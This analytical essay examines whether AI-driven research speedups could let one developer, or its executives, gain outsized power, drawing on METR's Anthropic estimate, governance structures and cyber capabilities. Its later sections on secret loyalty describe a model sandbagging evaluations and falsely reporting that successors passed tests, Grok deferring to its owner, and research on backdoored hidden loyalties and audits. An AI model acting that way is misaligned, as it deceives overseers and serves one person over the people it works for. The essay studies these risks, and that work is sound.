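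Models did worse when a task required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check. This works well for code and mathematics but is much harder for choosing a research direction, which is also the part of the loop that companies have automated least.

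The trend in METR's time horizons looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

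A bigger problem is that the tests may not resemble real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated task length at an 80 per cent success rate was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. Models that need frequent help can still speed up a company's research, but they can't replace its researchers.

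### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The closest thing to a measurement of s is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

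Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the team estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering the other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

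METR's tentative guess is that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's speed to about 1.7 times its earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which would mean the company reached it sooner than it recognised.

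People outside the company could not have seen this acceleration clearly. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal models make that hard to argue. An earlier Anthropic document gave an estimate of about 1.7, and newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

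The number is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's index underrated its older models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

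Better training methods could also account for some of the change. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. But METR's earlier period already included about a year of reasoning models, so their arrival can't explain all of the later increase.

METR's readers also have to take a lot on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It could disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions about risk. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a staff survey, because outsiders saw the internal data and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. I am more cautious about the 80 per cent figure than about the finding that progress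 had sped up.

A larger problem for the argument about leads is that the 1.9 figure compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, while the lead formula requires a comparison with rivals. If rivals had kept to their old pace, Anthropic would have gained 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 months on them in a year. If they had sped up by 1.4 times, it would have gained six months. But OpenAI matched Anthropic's best released model within days in November, so either OpenAI has sped up by a similar amount or Anthropic's extra lead is in models it has not released.

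### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

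Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded quite different in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November. He described recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he did not claim the process runs on its own, and that he insisted people would keep overseeing it.

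The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because Argon was one of the four Gemini 4 models whose rapid release Kavukcuoglu was explaining. They may reflect different standards. AI can do much useful work without making overall progress faster, especially if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Google also released the four models on a faster schedule, between 13 October and 18 November, but they differ in how they trade speed against depth and are not successive generations.

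The October report is better evidence about the pace of research, since it compared progress with an earlier trend and the interview apparently included no figure. The report doesn't rule out an acceleration that began later. If the report and METR's assessment are both right, two leading companies that used AI heavily for coding were getting very different results from it. Such differences would let one company widen its lead over another.

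### What could keep a lead from compounding

The most obvious obstacle to a widening lead is rivals with the same loop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use AI heavily in their research, and each can also use whatever models the others sell. The companies still seem to think that a small head start could matter a lot. Pistillo and colleagues quote one prediction that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". That would require the leader to have a stronger loop than its rivals, or r to be high enough to turn a few months' head start into a very large gap in capability.

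Leaks would slow the growth of the leader's lead. Suppose that half of the extra progress a leader makes reaches its follower through leaked methods. The lead then grows by half of (s − 1) × t, where s is the leader's speed relative to the follower's and t is the time elapsed. If the leader starts three months ahead and s = 3, then after six months it would be nine months ahead rather than 15. A single leak of a finished model's weights would help the follower more, because it would have the same model at once.

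Anthropic evidently worries about its knowledge helping competitors, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Researchers who change jobs can also spread this knowledge, because a training method that took years to discover may take only minutes to explain. They also know which ideas failed, which could save a new employer months of experiments. Competitors would learn less from these researchers if agents did most of the research and only a few people understood the results.

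Companies also publish less than they used to. In January 2026, Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis said that a pullback in open research and shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory were among the things slowing AI down (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Less publication slows everyone, but it probably hurts followers more, since they have more to learn from other people's papers.

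A shortage of chips also limits the loop, because automated researchers and their experiments both need chips. Better software can arrive in weeks, but new chip factories take years to build. A leader with a better model but fewer chips than its rival might run fewer copies and fewer experiments, and lose much of its advantage. If the leader also has the most chips, a shortage could protect its position, because a follower could not buy enough to catch up.

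## How command of internal models could narrow to a few leaders

A company with a large lead in AI still has thousands of employees, as well as directors and shareholders. If many of them can use its best model, or can see what others use it for, the lead gives no single person much power. In a scenario Forethought describes, the company restricts its strongest models for safety but exempts its executives, who also direct computing power to their own projects. AI models replace staff who could have refused an order, leaked it or resigned over it, and these models obey the leaders directly. Each of these steps can have an ordinary business reason, so a leader could take all of them without planning to seize power.

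### Access and computing power

Many employees of leading developers have been able to use helpful-only models. Forethought expects companies to limit that access as models become more dangerous, because every extra user could misuse the model or let someone steal it. OpenAI has already done this with the internal model that disproved the Erdős conjecture.

A chief executive can ask for an exception. She might say that unrestricted access would make her more productive, or that less monitoring would reduce the company's legal liability. Logs of her questions about competitors or regulators could come out in a lawsuit, so the company's lawyers might prefer not to keep them.

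*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI models, explains that ordinary controls on insiders work poorly against executives. Senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the people who review it. The report cites the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as examples of concentrated power without accountability. Outsiders still found out about these frauds. Former employees helped a journalist expose Theranos, and university researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring the exhaust of cars it had sold. Outsiders can't buy an internal model and test it in the same way.

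Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are the most likely to tamper with a model, and they rate insiders as a moderate threat. They also worry about junior engineers, who work directly with training data and model weights and attract less attention than an executive. An executive would usually need help from one of those engineers to alter a model, but not to use a model that already did what she asked.

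Access to an internal model is much more useful to someone who also has many chips to run it on. An employee with a small computing allowance can ask the model for advice, while an executive who controls the company's chips can set thousands of copies to work on a project for months. If one per cent of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 research agents ran around the clock, they would work 300 × 168 = 50,400 hours a week, as many as 1,260 people working 40 hours each.

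This comparison overstates how much the agents can do, because they still need people to steer them and spend much of their time waiting for replies. But no executive could put hundreds of employees on a private project without managers and colleagues noticing. In the company's accounts, 300 extra agents would look like a small rise in research use.

Leaders can also use their control of chips to weaken a team. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, could not overrule the people who allocated the chips. He resigned in May 2024 and explained why publicly, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

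### Employees as a check

Leaders who need many people's help have to give those people reasons to help. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how this restrains heads of state who try to dismantle the limits on their own power. They cannot openly grab power for its own sake, because they need a justification that a broad coalition will support. A chief executive who wants engineers to build something improper has the same problem until AI can do the engineers' work.

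Employees who object to a project can stop it if there are enough of them, or if the company would struggle to replace them. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. In 2024, a much smaller group protested against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 of them and kept the contract.

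Staff can stop a secret plan much more easily, because one person who talks may be enough. If each person who knows about the plan independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of n people reports it is 1 − 0.98^n. That is 98 per cent for 200 people, 64 per cent for 50 and about 10 per cent for five. The chance with five is probably even lower, because a leader would choose them for their loyalty.

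Outsiders get much of what they know about internal models from employees. The Axios report on unreleased models, for instance, depended on people who knew about the companies' internal debates and were willing to talk. As agents take over research, fewer people will have inside information to share.

### The contest for OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, uses the episode to ask who can stop an AI company. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him because they ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and investors had no vote on whom the board hired or fired.

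Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Microsoft, the largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take Microsoft's offer unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Other investors also pressed for his return. Four days after the dismissal, the two sides agreed that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

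The board lost because most of what it controlled depended on employees who could leave. Microsoft had chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology, and needed only the people. If they had left, the directors would have been in charge of a company with almost no staff.

Davidson's account of coups helps explain why nearly everyone signed so quickly. He told AXRP, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, that soldiers mostly join the side they expect to win, so a plotter has to make victory look certain. Similarly, once hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the letter, a colleague risked little by signing too and perhaps more by not signing.

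The crisis showed that OpenAI's employees could decide who ran the company, but not that they would restrain him. Employees check a leader only when they disagree with him and are willing to accept the consequences of saying so. In this case, they used their power to restore a chief executive removed by the board, which was responsible for overseeing him. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

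The same dispute could go differently at a company where models did nearly all the research. A rival could hire every employee and gain little, because most of the company's value would lie in its model weights and data centres. The dismissed chief executive would therefore gain little leverage by threatening to take the workforce with him, which would help a board with a sound legal case.

But the board would still need someone to carry out its decision. If the chief executive held the highest permissions on the company's systems, and had already replaced the administrators who could revoke them, he might keep using the models after his dismissal. The outcome would depend on who controlled the passwords and the data centres, and on how quickly a court could act. Automation would therefore weaken the staff's power both to save a leader from dismissal and to stop one.

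### Who can overrule leaders in 2026

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangements. When it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it created a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out its terms:

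- The share pays its owners nothing, and issuing new stock cannot dilute its vote.
- The founders keep the vote even if they give away nearly all their other shares.
- If most of them cannot agree how to use it, the vote follows the split among public shareholders.
- The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

The filing warns public investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic's leaders previously had no extra votes, and the company wanted to shield them from outside shareholders. Shares with extra votes are common among technology companies, though. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, so Anthropic's choice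 is weak evidence of its founders' intentions.

No founder can direct the special share alone. While all seven remain, Dario Amodei needs three others to agree with him, and his sister Daniela is one of the seven. If four founders left and the rules required only a majority of those remaining, two people could direct the share and so control just over half the votes.

However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. The founders have enough votes to elect the other three. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, describes an unusual rule for one of the trust's four seats. If the trust picks a new director for that seat, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and ask Anthropic's employees to vote on it.

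In a dispute, the trust can therefore rely on three seats and the founders on three, and the employees may decide who holds the seventh. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If AI agents replaced most of the staff, the few people the leaders had kept on would cast the deciding votes.

An empty board seat can matter as much as the voting rules. In October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats, so the board had three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere. Under the rules in force before the share sale, the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). He could have decided a tied vote about his own conduct, unless another rule required him to step aside.

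Outsiders also know little about how the trust works. Its founding agreement is not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque but reports that it can stop company decisions. The trustees choose their own successors. In October 2026, the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

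Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic's management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. If management can release a model without the board's approval, the board is even less likely to hear how an executive uses a model kept internal.

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's business, although it owns only 26 per cent of it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Halting a release has no effect on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, but the committee could still require new procedures for internal use if it knew they were needed.

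Many directors of the foundation that oversees OpenAI also sit on the company's board, so they are partly overseeing themselves. The company has tried to limit this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. But Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's framework, Altman, or someone designated in his place, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

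Other leading developers have simpler arrangements. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, and he holds most of SpaceX's votes. Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta and holds about 60 per cent of its votes. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, where the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a legal structure that would limit Google's control of their work, and Google turned them down in 2021.

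| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who could remove its head against his will |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four of seven and the founders three; employees may decide one of the trust's seats | The board |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board, or the foundation by replacing the board |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Musk | Nobody without Musk's consent, short of a court |
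| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody without Zuckerberg's consent, short of a court |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin together choose Alphabet's | Alphabet's management |

Musk and Zuckerberg could each keep his position even if every other shareholder wanted him out. The head of Google DeepMind could not, but the people able to overrule him are executives of the same corporate group, who might want the same thing from its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have overseers who can remove a chief executive, but those overseers would have to learn of the misuse and then win the kind of contest that OpenAI's board lost in 2023.

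### Models that obey a leader

A helpful-only model obeys whoever is using it, so it has no loyalty to any one person. If only the chief executive can use it, though, the effect is close to singular loyalty. A model with true singular loyalty would put the chief executive first even when it was working for other people.

Companies could create such models for ordinary reasons. Forethought imagines a developer that builds a model to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any lawful instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but managers argue that these would slow the work. The finished model will then carry out wrong but legal orders that a human engineer might have refused, possibly including an order to hide a loyalty in the next model.

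It is also hard to say exactly what the model should do instead. A chief executive has legitimate authority and gives hundreds of proper orders for each improper one. A model that demanded a justification for every order would be useless, and one that refused only illegal orders would have to judge whether an order was legal without knowing all the facts.

The closest public cases involve xAI's chatbot Grok. The system-prompt line about Musk and Trump appeared in February 2025. On 14 May Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often made similar claims. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. It did not name the person, but promised to publish Grok's prompts and tighten the review.

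In July, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to do this. xAI later explained that the model could identify itself as xAI's product and had searched for the company's or Musk's views in order to match them. The company then changed the prompt.

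The May incident shows that one insider could change how a model treated millions of people, despite a rule that someone else had to review the change. The July incident suggests that a model can defer to its owner without anyone telling it to. Neither incident establishes that Musk gave an order, and users could see Grok's deference in its searches. Nobody is known to have gained power from that deference. Users caught both problems quickly because Grok's answers were public and strange. A more careful change to a model with only five users, all chosen by the chief executive, could go unnoticed for much longer.

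### Secret loyalty

Forethought thinks executives of leading AI developers are the people most likely to give a model a secret loyalty. It worries most about loyalties that pass from one model to the next.

The process could start with a model that openly obeys the chief executive and already does most of the company's research. He tells it to give its successor a hidden preference for his interests. The model prepares the training data, runs the tests and reports that the successor passed. The successor then helps build the next model and passes on the preference in the same way. After several generations, the company might sell a model to a government. The government's inspectors would be looking for a loyalty that began in an earlier model they had never seen.

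A model secretly trained to be loyal to a chief executive could also deliberately do badly in tests of its abilities, so that outsiders underestimated it, or give his opponents poor advice. But he would have to trust the model, and if the secret training went slightly wrong, it might only pretend to be loyal.

Alex Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. This happened only when both models started from the same or closely matched base model. A company might therefore block this route by building each generation from scratch, but an automated researcher that intended to pass on a loyalty could try other routes.

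### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Researchers have tested this by training models with hidden objectives and asking other people, or other models, to find those objectives. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden tendency to exploit errors in the systems that scored its answers. Three of four teams discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The fourth team had neither the model's weights nor its training data. In a similar game, also in 2025, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

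Sheshadri and colleagues then ran a larger version of the test. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and succeeded if any was right.

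Using only ordinary conversation, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. On the models hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22 per cent. Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best tools for questioning it.

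Allowing ten guesses made the test easier, since an auditor of a real model would have to follow up the wrong ones. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The much stronger models of late 2026 would probably do better, although a developer with an even stronger internal model could hide things better too.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran the closest experiment to the scenario that worries Forethought, reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three models of different sizes to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. In other conversations it behaved like a normal assistant. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations that should have triggered it. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations where the user's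 views did not fit, and at most one in 100 about another politician.

The researchers then questioned the models with five standard techniques, collecting 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of prior knowledge. Auditors who did not know which politician the model favoured found nothing, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger the favouritism. Those who knew the politician's name succeeded between 0 and 17 per cent of the time, depending on the model and technique.

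The techniques clearly failed on these models. The auditors had no successes in 1,350 answers, across all three models, all five techniques and all three levels of knowledge that left out the name. Zero out of 30 for a single combination would be weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true success rate of about 10 per cent. It is less clear that the techniques would fail as badly on a broader loyalty, because a model that favours its owner in many situations gives auditors more chances to notice.

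Looking at the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had a small model rate random samples of the data by how worrying they seemed. In one mixture, five of the seven top-rated samples came from the hidden training. In the most diluted mixture, one of three did. A single such sample would be enough to start an investigation. The researchers warn that someone could design the data to escape this check.

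If a loyalty has to pass through several generations of models, auditors have several chances to find it. If each audit had AuditBench's 22 per cent success rate on the hardest models, at least one of five independent audits would find the loyalty about 71 per cent of the time (1 − 0.78^5). In practice, the audits would probably miss the same things, in which case five would be little better than one.

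The experiments also assume that the company is honest with its auditors. Auditors did best when they had the training data, and a chief executive can influence whether they get it and whether it is complete. If he suspects that they will look for a loyalty to him, he can send them an edited copy. But his name would be the obvious one for them to try, so that loyalty might be easier to find than loyalty to an unknown politician was in the experiments.

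### How much leaders still need other people

In 2026 no chief executive could do all this alone, because even Anthropic and Google DeepMind still needed people for much of their research. Training a frontier model also involves specialists in data, testing and computing systems, and leaves records that several of them can read. Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that it would be very hard to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. More than a year later, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the intelligence and awareness of their situation to scheme on someone's behalf over a long period.

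A leader depends on people outside the company as well. Anthropic and OpenAI run much of their AI in other companies' data centres, and those companies could cut them off. Investors and lenders supply money for chips and can ask what the chips are for. Even the leader's closest allies may object. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction, which is some evidence that they would not all follow one person whatever that person did.

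These are strong reasons to doubt that anyone had hidden a sophisticated loyalty in a leading model by late 2026. They are weaker reasons to doubt that someone will do so later, because the companies expect to automate the whole research process by 2028. Even when staff are involved, they can see little of what the models do. People at Anthropic already read only a tiny fraction of the agent transcripts that its monitors flag.

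Hidden training is difficult, but an executive who already has an unrestricted model and enough chips can misuse the model without training anything. She can also keep the number of people who know about her project very small. Cloud companies would see how much computing power she used but not necessarily what she asked the model to do. Her staff can limit her only if the project needs their work, or if one of them can see it and is willing to speak up.

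## What a lead in cyber, persuasion and strategy could do

The argument's fourth premise is that the people who direct a model can turn its capabilities into money, influence or force. Writers who worry about this mostly focus on hacking, persuasion and planning. A strong model is not enough to gain power through any of these, because a leader's opponents have models too. The premise therefore depends on how much the best model can do that people with the second-best model can't prevent.

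### Breaking into computer systems

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some let an outsider read or change data the owner meant to protect. The software's maker can't fix such a flaw until it learns of it. Until then, anyone else who knows about the flaw may be able to break into machines that run the software, and the machines' owners have no fix to install.

A company leader could use a lead in cyber to spy on people without damaging anything. If a regulator is deciding whether to inspect her company, she could read the draft decision and lobby against it before anyone announces it. If her directors are about to vote on her future, she could read their messages and learn who is wavering. The victims might never find out. She could also threaten to shut something down, but a threat reveals that someone has the ability to do it and prompts a search for that person.

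Her advantage ends when the maker repairs the flaw. A researcher may report it, another model may find it, or a victim may notice the break-in and work out how it happened. Suppose makers repair 10 per cent of her remaining secret flaws each month. The chance that any one flaw still works after six months is 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent. Breaking into a well-protected system may require several flaws at once. If it takes three, and makers repair them independently, the chance that all three still work after six months is 0.9^18, or about 15 per cent.

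A leader whose model keeps finding new software flaws is better off than someone with a fixed collection. If the model finds 50 flaws a month and software makers fix 10 per cent of her stock each month, the stock settles at 500, because at that point she loses 50 a month too. Her advantage lasts for as long as her model finds flaws that other people's models miss.

#### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

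Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The company wrote that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic gave nearly 50 partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before similar models spread. It later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

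Anthropic's staff had been using the model for at least six weeks when the company announced it. For a time, a private company decided who could search the world's software for vulnerabilities with the best tool available, and it gave its own employees access first. This is the closest known case to one company having exclusive access to the best hacking tool. There is no public sign that anyone at Anthropic abused the model, and the company expected other developers to have similar models before long.

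In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to complete takeover, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

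A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the simulation in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be chance. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, focused on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

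Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A leader who wanted to read the files of a national regulator or a rival AI developer would probably face well-defended systems.

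The model's results kept improving as the institute let it use more computing power, up to the limit of the test. The writer Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded that defenders must spend more on finding flaws in a system than attackers spend on exploiting them. If he is right, a company with an enormous stock of chips has an advantage even over defenders who can use the same model. Defenders can share the cost, though, since one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it.

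#### The attack on HAWK

Mythos Preview also found flaws in the mathematics behind computer security. HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a website or a software update is genuine. The US standards agency NIST was considering it for use in a world with quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography worked with the model for about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. They found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

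The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. It gave Anthropic no power over anyone, because larger keys remain impractical to break and nobody was relying on HAWK yet.

A similar flaw in a widely used signature scheme would be more useful to a leader than most software flaws. She might be able to pass off her own software as a genuine update, and the flaw would take longer to fix because everyone would have to switch to another scheme. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and shared it with the US government and industry partners before publishing it on 28 July, so only a small circle knew about it for several weeks. The company acknowledged that researchers still need to decide what to do if a model breaks a scheme that people depend on.

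Having to check a result can delay the people who want to use it. Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model found the improvement in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. A leader with four aides might need even longer. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researcher could run it, and most ways of breaking into a computer can be checked the same way.

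#### The backlog of unfixed flaws

Finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The May figures below come from a post on the security site Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
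|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share repaired | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |

The share of repaired flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. Even a repaired flaw remains useful against anyone who has not installed the update.

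The flaws that Anthropic has not reported matter more for a leader's power. By November its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed flaws to the software's maintainers. That leaves up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws that the maintainers may not know about, though some will be duplicates or trivial. The company says it lacks the capacity to report them faster. An insider who wanted secret flaws could start with this list without running a search.

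Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later confirm what the company knew and when. Its ledger of these fingerprints had 7,349 entries in November. This is only a partial check, because the ledger would not include a flaw that someone at the company meant to keep secret.

The raw counts exaggerate the danger somewhat. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the ledger about five months after Project Glasswing began. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the findings as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent of them. The number of repairs is also uncertain, because the dashboard listed 421 when the detailed ledger showed 202. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them, so secret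 knowledge of those flaws had lost its value without any disclosure.

#### From access to power

By November 2026 Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and biologists. The public could buy the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with safeguards that limit hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the new model scored 76.3 per cent in the company's own tests of simulated attacks, while the earlier Mythos 5.1, also restricted, scored 61.7 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5, an ordinary product, scored 67.6 per cent with its safeguards removed, beating Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general sale. Insiders' advantage over the public may come largely from being allowed to use versions without safeguards.

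Rival developers and vetted defenders also have strong models, so insiders do not have this advantage over everyone. A leader would also have to turn what she stole into power. Knowing a regulator's plans helps her lobby against them but does not give her the regulator's powers. Blackmail might give her control of one official, but that official could go to the police. Forethought describes a more direct route, in which someone hacks a military's autonomous weapons, but this requires armies that already depend on such weapons. In 2026, a leader could use hacking to get information and cause disruption, which could help with a plan to gain control but would not make anyone obey her.

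### Changing people's minds

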